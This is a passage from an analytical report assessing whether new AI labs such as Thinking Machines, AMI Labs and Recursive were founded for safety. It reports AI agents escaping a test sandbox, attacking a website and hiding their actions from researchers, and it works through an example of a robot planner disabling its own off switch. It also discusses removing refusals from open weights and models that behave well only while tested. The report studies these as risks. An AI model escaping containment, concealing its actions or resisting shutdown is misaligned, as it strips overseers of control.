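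Nvidia's chief executive had put the cost of building a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $50–60 billion, or 25 to 30 times what the lab had raised in 2025. Whoever pays for it will want a lot of revenue. Nvidia also has a reason to like open models, because every organisation that runs one needs chips.

The lab has struggled to keep its founders. According to Contrary Research, Murati recruited Schulman, Barret Zoph, Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz as her co-founders. Tulloch left for Meta in 2025, and Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Observer reports that five founding members went to Meta, which reportedly began recruiting them aggressively after Murati turned down a $1 billion offer for the company. Soumith Chintala left Meta for the lab and became its chief technology officer.

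Murati's view in June 2026, as summarised in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026), was that AI has too few structural checks. Reflecting on OpenAI, she said that decision-making "should not hinge on one person", and that her lab's more open approach was partly a response to this concern.

Press reports on the 2025 funding round said that Murati's vote on the Thinking Machines board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. If those terms still hold, she can decide board votes alone. There is a case for this arrangement, since a founder with a secure majority can refuse an investor who wants a risky release, and OpenAI's crisis showed how quickly a board's authority can collapse. But it protects the public only as long as Murati's judgement is good. Publishing weights and research lets outsiders examine the company's past work but gives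 them no power to block its future decisions.

### The four tests applied to Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines fails the reason test. Without its paragraph on safety, the founding text would still describe a company that trains capable models, helps customers adapt them and publishes research. The later mission is closer to a safety argument, because it aims to keep people involved and power dispersed. But the company did not set it out at length until 17 months after the launch, so it counts for less in this test.

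The company's openness could improve safety by making models easier to study. Because researchers could study open weights directly, they discovered how easily someone can remove a model's refusals, and Tinker makes such work cheaper. Its early users included Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and teams at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley. But openness could instead reduce safety if open models help attackers more than defenders.

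Yet the company's defence of Inkling weakens this case. If Inkling adds little danger because people can already download similar models, it probably adds little to safety research for the same reason. Tinker contributes more, but it worked with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen before Inkling existed, so a company could offer it to safety researchers without training a frontier model. Helping safety research is therefore a better reason to offer Tinker than to found the lab.

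Thinking Machines shows little sign of having sacrificed much for safety. Giving away weights loses the company some sales, but it also attracts customers who want to fine-tune a model and run it on their own hardware, and serving them is the company's business. Investors valued the company at $12 billion, so it had reason to refuse Meta's reported offer without any devotion to safety. Delaying the release of the smaller models' weights was a real sacrifice, but the delays lasted days or weeks.

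Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that the company's later models need not be open, and that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Holding back a model that customers badly wanted would be much stronger evidence on the cost test.

The lab does better on conduct. It tested its models before releasing them, brought in outsiders, explained its reasoning and admitted what it had not worked out. It was slow to act on its promise to share safety methods. The four posts from September and October 2025 on its research blog, Thinking Machines' *Connectionism*, were all about ways to train and run models. In July 2026 the company said it would soon offer grants for safety research on Tinker.

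Thinking Machines Lab still needs to publish the conditions under which it would stop a staged release. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the results of each stage determined when a future model was released or whether the company had already chosen the date.

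## Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and the denial of extinction risk

Like Sutskever, Yann LeCun left a senior post at a leading AI company, raised more than a billion dollars and set out to build AI by a new method. But LeCun does not believe that AI might kill everyone. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him as saying that he isn't worried "at all". He held the same view long before he had a company to promote. In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Taylor (2023) reported that he considered the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

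Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs (short for Advanced Machine Intelligence), shows that a famous scientist can start a frontier lab without fearing AI. So when another founder leaves a big company, raises a lot of money and promises a new method, those actions are not evidence that the founder's talk about safety is sincere.

### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and launched its AI research lab, FAIR. According to Observer, AMI began as a project inside FAIR with Mark Zuckerberg's support. Meta then focused on catching up with its competitors, and LeCun decided to "just leave the company, try to accelerate the development". He had also realised he could raise the money himself. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. Nothing in this account concerns safety, and LeCun left partly to speed up development.

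AMI announced its first big funding round on 10 March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, not counting the new money. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) lists Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment firm among the investors that co-led the round. Nvidia also invested, as it did in Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, so Nvidia has backed founders with very different opinions about the danger of AI.

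LeCun is AMI's executive chairman. The chief executive is Alex LeBrun, a former head of engineering at FAIR and a co-founder of Nabla, a health AI company that became AMI's first partner. Saining Xie is chief science officer, according to Serena's *AMI Labs*. The company plans applications in industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare, but has given few details. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report from that September, quotes Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's world model work, as saying the company was in a "research and building phase".

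### Whether language models will fall short

LeCun's case against extinction risk goes roughly like this:

1. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will not reach human-level intelligence.
2. A wish to dominate does not come with intelligence, so an AI will pursue only the objectives that people give it.
3. Giving AI good objectives and safeguards is ordinary engineering, and progress is gradual enough for engineers to get it right.

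LeCun supports the claim about language models by comparing them with people and animals. In the slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that any house cat can plan complex actions. According to Dina, he also thinks small children learn more about the world by looking at it than the largest chatbots learn from everything written on the internet. Sutskever uses a very similar example about driving, and he too thinks today's methods lack something important. The two largely agree about the science, but only Sutskever concludes that the world needs a lab devoted to safe superintelligence.

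By October 2026 LeCun had told an audience in Seoul that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That is a large exception, because software includes hacking, which the most alarming AI incidents of the year involved. Biology may be another exception. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude helped discover a new enzyme system, although "helped" leaves open how much of the work people did. LeCun may still be right that language models will never plan like a cat, but an AI doesn't need to understand the physical world to do serious damage through a computer.

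Even if LeCun is completely right about the limits of language models, that would only show that other companies' systems are less dangerous than people fear. AMI exists to remove those limits. According to Observer, he said in June at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, that AMI's approach could lead to systems that anticipate the results of their actions, plan, reason, and go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". His case for the safety of AMI's own systems therefore depends on his claims about motives and engineering.

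### Joint-embedding prediction

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It centres on a world model, which learns to predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. He thinks such a model should not try to predict every detail. Nobody can predict exactly how each leaf on a tree will move in the next second, so a system that has to draw every leaf wastes effort on guesses.

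His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, *z*, which summarises the scene. A predictor, *g*, takes the current summary and a proposed action, *a*, and outputs the summary it expects next. In its simplest form:

*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. During training, the computer compares *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ with the encoder's summary of what actually happened next, which can omit details such as leaves, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

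This training can fail if the encoder gives every image the same summary, because every prediction would then be perfect but the model would be useless. Researchers can prevent this by freezing a trained encoder or by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the summaries spread out.

Leaving out detail also makes planning faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a comparison in which one JEPA model needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a system that generated images of the future needed about 4 minutes.

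### Planning with guardrails

A language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and its developer trains it to avoid harmful answers. LeCun's system would instead search for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost. In his 2022 paper, a cost module with two parts does the scoring. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, which training cannot change. The critic learns from experience to estimate future costs.

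AMI Labs describes its systems as planning actions to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". A simple way to write this for a plan of *n* actions is to choose *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ so as to minimise

*T*(*ẑ*ₙ) + *w* × [*G*(*ẑ*₁) + … + *G*(*ẑ*ₙ)]

*T* is the task cost, which measures how far the final predicted situation is from the goal. *G* is the guardrail cost, which measures how unsafe each predicted situation is, and *w* is the weight engineers give to safety. A real system could have several guardrails, each with its own weight.

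Suppose a robot arm has to move a hot pan 60 centimetres across a worktop, and someone's hand is resting beside the direct route. The task cost is 1 for each centimetre between the pan and its goal at the end of the plan. The guardrail measures how many centimetres closer than 20 the pan comes to the hand, and its weight is 2. The planner compares three plans:

| Plan | Final distance from goal | Closest predicted approach to the hand | Task cost | Weighted guardrail cost | Total |
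|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight across | 0 cm | 5 cm | 0 | 2 × 15 = 30 | 30 |
| Curve round the hand | 4 cm | 22 cm | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Stay still | 60 cm | 30 cm | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Because of the guardrail, the planner chooses a route that curves round the hand and stops slightly short, rather than the straight route. The robot then carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

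A user can get a harmful answer from a chatbot by persuading it to ignore its safety training. The advantage of this design is that the cook in this example could not do the same with the arm, because its guardrail is part of the calculation that selects every action. This is what LeCun means when he says that AI should be safe by design and not by fine-tuning.

### How the guardrails could fail

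The guardrail scores predicted situations, so it is only as good as the predictions. *Library of Hands* (2026) tested three world models trained on data from real robots, two of which have JEPA in their names. In a simulated kitchen, the models got the direction of the robot's commands wrong by 22 to 39 degrees, and the error changed when the camera moved. That error would shift the end of a 30-centimetre movement 11 to 19 centimetres to one side. In the worst case, the pan that should have cleared the hand by 22 centimetres would clear it by 3, and the predicted guardrail cost would still be zero. Replanning after every action helps only if the camera reveals the mistake before the pan reaches the hand.

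Engineers can also write the guardrail badly. Suppose a shelf blocks the curved route in the example. Going straight across has a penalty of 30 and staying still has a penalty of 60, so the arm passes 5 centimetres from the hand. Raising the weight above 4 would give staying still the lower penalty, but the engineers would have to know this in advance for every task. They could forbid close approaches instead, but they would still have to define a close approach, and the arm might stop working in a crowded kitchen. A rule that covers only hands also wouldn't protect someone's face.

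Many guardrails would have to be learned from examples because nobody can write a formula for "harm". But a planner searches for plans that score well, so it will tend to find the cases that a learned guardrail gets wrong. Suppose a thousand available plans are dangerous and the guardrail correctly penalises 99 per cent of them. The other ten carry no penalty, and if one of them is quicker than every safe plan, the planner will choose it.

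Another problem is that JEPA leaves out some information. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of JEPAs in which higher levels plan further ahead and give the lower levels subgoals. Its five authors, who include LeCun and Rabbat, all list AMI as an affiliation. In one simulated test, the planner controlled an agent while a second object moved independently through four rooms and occasionally jumped to a random place. The higher levels kept track of the agent but lost much of the information about the other object's location.

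Leaving out detail about things that move independently and unpredictably makes planning at the higher levels more efficient. In a simulated maze, adding two higher levels raised the planner's success rate from 18 to 73 per cent with less computing. But people also move this way, so a guardrail that protects them would have to work at the lowest level, which keeps the detail but covers only a short way ahead. By then the planner may already have chosen a route through a busy corridor. The loss of detail was small in tests where a robot handled objects, so the problem may matter more for robots that travel.

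### A planner on a real robot

The best recent evidence on how well such planners work comes from *RoboJEPA* (2026), by Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, who did the work at Meta's FAIR and at Mila, a Canadian research institute. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) nevertheless treats *RoboJEPA* as part of AMI's research programme, and reports that one of its senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, has joined the company.

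The researchers trained predictors of different sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, on about 15,000 hours of video from 23 datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. They tested the predictors on a single Franka robot arm with two cameras. For each task, they gave the planner one picture of the finished result and no intermediate steps. The planner used the world model to search for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome was closest to the picture. For context, the researchers also tested two existing robot models that follow written instructions.

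| Model | Grasp an object | Lift it | Pick it up and place it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The planner improved with size and beat the two other models at grasping and lifting, but did worse at the hardest task. The comparison is inexact, because a picture and a written instruction give a robot different information, and the other models' developers had tuned them on data from this type of robot. Planning with the largest model took several seconds, even on multiple graphics processors, which is long enough for a person to move a hand into the robot's way.

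A robot that fails to lift an object half the time is no threat to humanity, which supports LeCun's lack of concern about current AI. But the experiment did not test guardrails, because the planner minimised only the distance to the goal. The planners in *H-JEPA* also minimise only this distance.

*Traj-LeWM* (2026) comes a little closer, because its planner scores the whole path, as a guardrail would have to, and not just the end point. In 20 short movements with a real robot arm, it got close to the goal without a collision 14 times, compared with 10 for a planner without this feature. The paper describes the result as preliminary, and a difference of four in 20 could easily be luck. The test also did not measure whether the arm gives up the task when the only path is dangerous.

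### The wish to dominate

LeCun's claim about motives predates AMI. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate because evolution gave them a drive to survive and compete, while AI did not evolve and so has no such drive unless someone builds it in. Chess programs play well without seeking power, so the argument seems right, though incomplete.

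But by Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily want to protect people either. It could also take control without wanting power for itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered the 2019 article with the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. If someone might switch the robot off and it can prevent that, its best plan for fetching coffee includes doing so.

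The same thing happens with the arm and the pan. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the cook will switch the arm off before it starts, leaving the pan 60 centimetres from its goal. That raises the expected cost of the curved route from 4 to 9.6. If the arm can first push the switch out of reach for an extra cost of 1, the total is 5, so it will push the switch away even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

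LeCun replied to Russell that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. A guardrail that added a penalty of more than 4.6 for touching the switch would solve this case. But engineers would have to anticipate this case and every other way a capable planner could stop people from interfering. LeCun and Russell mainly disagree about whether designers will find the important cases in time. Russell's example is a more serious problem for AMI than for a chatbot company because AMI's systems would choose every action by minimising a cost function.

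Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, makes a similar argument. In a September 2026 interview that Ma summarises, he imagined an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton accepts that intelligence can help an AI understand an instruction. He worries that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, and that a much smarter AI would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

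LeCun has underestimated how far his fellow prize-winners, Bengio and Hinton, disagree with him. In a Facebook exchange reproduced in a comment on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he said he thought neither of them believed there was a significant probability that AI would kill us all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development and had written about the risk to civilisation. In October 2026, Forlini described LeCun as the only one of the three who was not deeply concerned.

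### Leaky sandboxes

The incidents of 2026 tested his claim about ordinary engineering. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. LeCun told Fortune that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to, but the sandboxes (sealed environments for testing software) were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made much the same criticism of the labs that week.

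LeCun is right that the sandbox failed, that a better one might have prevented the attack, and that OpenAI had told the agents to look for ways to exploit software. But the agents seem to have gone well beyond this instruction. Ma describes a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents. Hinton points out that they worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they did from the human researchers.

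According to Hinton, nobody asked the agents to do these things. They probably did them because it helped with the task, as Hinton and Russell predict. If LeCun means instead that the agents were only pursuing the goal they had been given, he is describing the problem that worries Hinton, not refuting it.

OpenAI disclosed further hacks in late September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. LeCun could say that OpenAI's engineering was still poor, and he may be right, but the same could be said of any escape after it happens. His explanation would be easier to test if he specified in advance what a good sandbox looks like. If independent security experts agreed that a sandbox met his standard and an agent still escaped, he would have a reason to change his mind.

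In Seoul, LeCun argued against slowing down AI development, saying that with proper safety standards it is safer than building jets. Jets are very safe partly because regulators certify each design, outside investigators study every serious crash, and authorities can ground a whole fleet. Hinton wants similar oversight for AI. He compares it to the approval of medicines and wants the government to have independent evaluators test models. If AI is like aviation, LeCun's comparison supports that kind of oversight, and slowing down when a design fails.

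He also said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so an AI that could rule humanity cannot appear suddenly. RoboJEPA gives some small-scale reason to doubt this. The model's prediction errors fell smoothly as the researchers used more computing power, but no version could push an object towards a target until training passed a certain amount of computing, after which all of them began to succeed. Part of this sudden change may come from scoring each attempt as either a success or a failure. Still, the smooth fall in errors gave little warning of when the ability would appear. A dangerous ability could appear in the same way, although LeCun can fairly reply that pushing a box is far simpler than ruling humanity.

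### A safety justification without doom

Safety could justify AMI's founding even though LeCun denies extinction risk. Someone could found a lab because today's AI is too unreliable for hospitals and factories, make real sacrifices to fix that, and never think about extinction. AMI claimed in its March funding announcement that its systems would be "controllable and safe", as reported in The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026).

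LeCun was already using the phrase "controllable and safe" at Meta, so he did not invent it for AMI's investors. It was in his 2024 slides, and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* has the transcript of a talk from his time there in which he used it for the same research programme. But safety came last in his list of aims, after learning world models, memory and planning, and it was not why he left Meta. Without that aim, AMI would still hire the same researchers to build the same world models, and *H-JEPA* would be the same paper. A company selling to factories also needs guardrails whatever it thinks about safety in general, because factories won't buy robots that hit people. AMI therefore fails the reason test, and "controllable and safe" is safety language, though probably sincere.

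LeCun's proposed mechanism is much better, because he can say exactly how his design would make AI safer and others could prove him wrong. Researchers could give the same tasks to one of AMI's planners and to an agent built on a language model, try to prompt both into dangerous actions, and count how often each one complies. They could then add hazards that the engineers had not foreseen. If the planner did no better, the main argument for safety by design would be much weaker. AMI could run a small version of this test now on a robot arm.

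AMI shows no sign of having given up anything for safety. It sells no product, but it has none ready to sell, and it has announced no limit on what it will build. LeCun's one serious worry about AI is that a handful of companies in Silicon Valley or China could build everyone's assistants, in which case, he told the VivaTech audience, "democracy is in big trouble". So he wants free, open models as an alternative and objects to blocking them in the name of safety. That aim is public-spirited, but he pursues it mainly as an adviser to Project Tapestry, an effort to build a shared global model, and he did not found AMI for it.

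AMI has promised to work with other researchers through open publications and open source, which outsiders can check, and it has published the paper and code for *H-JEPA*. It has also promised that its systems will be controllable, but it has not yet tested that promise in this work. If AMI published a planner with a guardrail in its formula and reported how often the guardrail failed, that would be better evidence than anything LeCun has said about extinction.

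## New labs that gave reasons other than safety

AMI's promise of "controllable and safe" AI would mean very little if every new lab made a similar one. Labs whose founders had other reasons for starting them, and no particular need to mention safety, best show how common such promises are. Five such labs serve as the comparison: Reflection AI, Humans&, Periodic Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence. All five began after the OpenAI crisis, with researchers from leading labs among their founders.

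### Open models and AI for teams

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both from DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in early 2024 and spent its first year building coding agents in stealth, according to FutureSearch. The company later took on a different purpose. Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (2025) announced on 9 October 2025 that it had raised $2 billion to build "frontier open intelligence accessible to all". It argues as follows:

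1. AI advanced because researchers shared their ideas openly.
2. A few closed labs now have the most capable models.
3. If that continues, they will control the money, computing power and talent that AI requires, and nobody else will be able to catch up.
4. Open models could prevent this if they became good enough to be everyone's obvious choice, but there is little time left to build them.

Reflection's argument resembles the usual safety argument for founding a lab, but its concern is that a few companies will own AI, while Sutskever and Musk fear that nobody will be able to control it.

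In a section on safety, Reflection argued that outside researchers can find risks and hold developers to account when they can study a system. It promised to evaluate models before release, research ways to prevent misuse and set standards for deployment. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, which led Thinking Machines to propose releasing models in stages, but Reflection did not discuss this problem. Its plan would be the same without the safety section, which it published about a year and a half after its founding. By FutureSearch's count, Reflection has since raised about $4.6 billion in total, and its March 2026 round valued it at $25 billion before the new money.

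Humans& is closer to the other half of Thinking Machines' mission, AI that works with people. Andi Peng, one of its founders, had worked at Anthropic on a team that tried to keep the company's AI from lying or damaging users' mental health. Antena 3's *Un start-up de inteligență artificială, evaluat la miliarde de dolari*, which relays an interview in The New York Times, reports that she came to see AI built to replace workers as a bigger problem. She said Anthropic liked to point out that its models could work alone for 8, 24 or 50 hours, but that this had never motivated her.

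Peng therefore left a lab founded in the name of safety, and work that many people would call safety work, for a reason that had little to do with safety. Her co-founders were Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He from xAI, Stanford professor Noah Goodman, and Georges Harik, Google's seventh employee. They started the company around October 2025, and by January it had about 20 staff and had raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. Harik's explanation was that "no one really accomplishes anything alone". Zelikman, the chief executive, said the model would coordinate with people and other AIs to help people do more and bring them closer together, according to Liberal.gr's *Η startup Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης Humans& συγκέντρωσε 480 εκατ. δολα*. Keeping people involved might also make AI easier to oversee, but neither founder made that argument.

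### Science and learning from experience

Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led materials research at DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs in May 2025, according to Contrary Research. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) quotes their launch statement, which gives their goal as "to create an AI scientist." They argued that intelligence is not enough for science, because somebody has to check ideas against reality. Periodic is therefore building automated laboratories where its AI can run experiments. These would produce data that exists nowhere else, including the failed results that scientists seldom publish. Periodic raised $300 million in its first round.

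In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, Çubuk gave as his reasons for leaving that it was proving difficult to build a laboratory inside a big software company, and that physicists and language model researchers don't usually work together. Periodic is the least clear case of a frontier lab among the five, since it is starting with a specialised model for designing superconductors and hopes to generalise from there. Someone might ask an AI that runs its own laboratory to make something dangerous, but Periodic's first laboratory makes solid materials from powders, which is less alarming than some alternatives.

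David Silver started Ineffable Intelligence in London after leaving DeepMind. "Our mission is to make first contact with superintelligence," he said. The British company register shows that the investor George Rose set up the company in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Ineffable says its first funding round was the largest seed round in European history, and Nvidia's venture arm reportedly contributed at least $250 million of it.

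Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. The investors Huang and Lin explain in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it would have no pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of human writing. They ask what it means to build a mind that is not a copy of our own, which is a question about safety as well as science. A model trained on human writing at least learns how people talk about right and wrong, whereas a superlearner would depend much more on the rewards its designers chose. Silver's stated mission does not address this.

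### A lab for recursive self-improvement

Recursive Superintelligence, now called Recursive, wants AI to take over AI research. Its founders include Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, who led work on self-improvement at DeepMind. NeuronFeed dates the founding to late 2025. This is consistent with Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), which described the company in May 2026 as only months old. At that time, the company had fewer than 30 staff and a valuation of $4.65 billion.

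In its launch statement, Recursive argued that "the fastest path to superintelligence" is AI that repeatedly improves itself. It said that as computing power and data grow, automated methods tend to replace hand-designed ones. The company plans to automate AI research first and then apply the same approach to other sciences.

AI research is unusually easy to automate because much of it happens on computers. An automated system would work roughly like this:

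1. It looks for a weakness in the current model, such as losing track of long tasks.
2. It proposes a change to the model's design, data or training.
3. It writes the code and trains a small test version.
4. It compares the test version with the current model and keeps the change if the results are better.
5. It uses the improved model to look for the next weakness.

The last step makes the process recursive. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* reports that Socher reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which coming up with ideas, carrying them out and validating the results are all automatic. He considers asking one AI to improve another merely improvement.

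In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could produce an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If each new generation of AI takes *d* times as much research as the one before, and the AI doing the research works *s* times as fast, the time between generations is multiplied by *d*/*s*.

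If the first generation takes 12 months, *d* is 1.5 and *s* is 2, the next takes 9 months and the one after that just under 7. In theory, an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years, but shortages of chips and electricity would slow progress well before then. If *s* is only 1.2, the second generation takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement is about which case is more realistic.

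The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help. However, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) considers a reason for it to play up the acceleration. Even if the estimate is right, a single doubling doesn't show that the next generation of models will speed up research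 by as much again.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is more moderate. In Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, he says researchers have for years used older models to help write the code for newer ones, and attempts to have AI train better AI have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps. He calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

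### Why self-improvement frightens people

Aguirre worries mainly about speed. AI works much faster than people, so the more of the research it does, the less time anyone has to notice a problem and respond.

The AI's aims could also change as it improves itself. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain compares the process to a family tree, in which each AI creates a child that is supposed to be better than itself. Somebody has to define "better", and people might ask each AI to refine the definition. After a few generations, the AI could be quite different from the one people approved. Even a small risk at each step adds up. If each generation has a 97 per cent chance of passing on its aims intact, and later generations never repair earlier mistakes, the aims have only about a 54 per cent chance of surviving 20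 generations. OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, thinks self-improvement could also help with alignment.

Competition makes it harder to wait until someone has settled these questions. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. He also analyses how to decide whether to start when another party faces the same choice. For example, two labs might both believe that a disaster is 30 per cent likely if only the other starts, 25 per cent likely if both do, and impossible if neither does. Each lab should then wait if it trusts the other to wait, and start if it doesn't. A new lab that announces self-improvement as its whole purpose gives the others less reason to wait.

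The Decoder reports that Rocktäschel borrows the idea of an "information barrier" from the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem. The barrier is the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with it, and Recursive wants to get past it by automating science. That may be the only way to continue making discoveries beyond the barrier, but the barrier is also part of the danger, because people who can't keep up with the research can't easily tell whether it is going wrong.

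### Two AIs testing each other

The precaution most closely associated with Recursive is rainbow teaming, which Rocktäschel worked on before he co-founded the company. One AI searches for prompts that make another misbehave, and the second learns to resist them. This repeats for many rounds, with the first AI looking for new weaknesses each time. NDTV presents the method as far more rigorous than what a human team could manage alone. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a post by GV, the Google venture fund that co-led the investment, praises the founders for pioneering "continuous safety loops" of this kind.

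Rainbow teaming is useful because people can't think of every attack, and a system that keeps changing needs constant testing. But the attacking AI needs a standard for what counts as misbehaviour, which brings back Zittrain's question about who defines "better". If the same process produces both AIs, they may share the same blind spots. A model that can tell when it is being attacked could behave well only during attacks.

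Under Socher's definition, validation has to be automatic, so a loop that waits for a person to approve each new generation doesn't count as recursive self-improvement. The company could require such approval anyway, or commit to stopping when tests turn up certain results. Either would sacrifice some of the advantage that Recursive is supposed to get from running without interruption. When Recursive agreed in July 2026 to spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud services, Socher said that its lead would compound "as our research loops run autonomously" (Amazon, 2026). He also expects to have consumer products within quarters, so Recursive will face commercial pressure sooner than Safe Superintelligence planned to.

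### How often founders mention safety

The table sorts labs by the role of safety in the purpose they or their founders stated around launch (for Reflection, around its relaunch). Safety can be the reason for the lab, one aim among several, a passing phrase or absent. "Absent" means only that the stated purpose leaves safety out, since a founder may well have discussed it elsewhere. The last four rows are for contrast.

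| Lab | Founded | Main reason given | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Early 2024; relaunched October 2025 | Open models | One aim, in the relaunch |
| Humans& | About October 2025 | AI that helps people work together | Absent |
| Periodic Labs | May 2025 | An AI scientist | Absent |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | AI that learns from its own experience | Absent |
| Recursive | Late 2025 | AI that improves itself | Passing phrase |
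| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Safe superintelligence | The reason |
| xAI | March 2023 | Understanding the universe | One aim, in Musk's launch remarks |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Public launch February 2025 | AI that people can understand and adapt | One aim |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | World models | One aim |

None of the five comparison labs gave safety as its reason for being founded. One made safety an aim, three did not mention it, and for one, Recursive, it appears only in a passing phrase. Recursive was the hardest to classify because that phrase comes from its investor and from press coverage of its founders' work.

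The zero is uninformative because this section includes only labs that gave other reasons. It is more informative that two of the five mentioned safety at all, but five hand-picked labs are a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true share among new labs could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. The sample also leaves out Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three other prominent Google researchers and engineers launched in August 2026 to pursue self-improving AI. Adding it would change the share from 40 per cent to either 33 or 50, depending on whether it mentioned safety.

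Still, three counterexamples are enough to show that new labs don't have to use safety language, and they can raise money without it. Investors have put about $6 billion into the comparison labs, not counting Ineffable, and Nvidia has backed at least four of the five. Silver raised a record sum to pursue superintelligence without making safety part of his stated mission. So a founder who talks about safety probably isn't doing it just to satisfy investors, which makes the talk slightly better evidence of sincerity than if funding depended on it. It might still help with recruiting, since many AI researchers worry about what they are building.

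## What the labs have published, signed and let others test

Outsiders can check whether a lab has published its safety rules, signed an agreement or let someone else test a model before release, but not whether its founder cares about safety. Of the four main labs, xAI has the longest record on these points, though it later weakened or dropped several of its commitments.

### The Seoul commitments and xAI's draft

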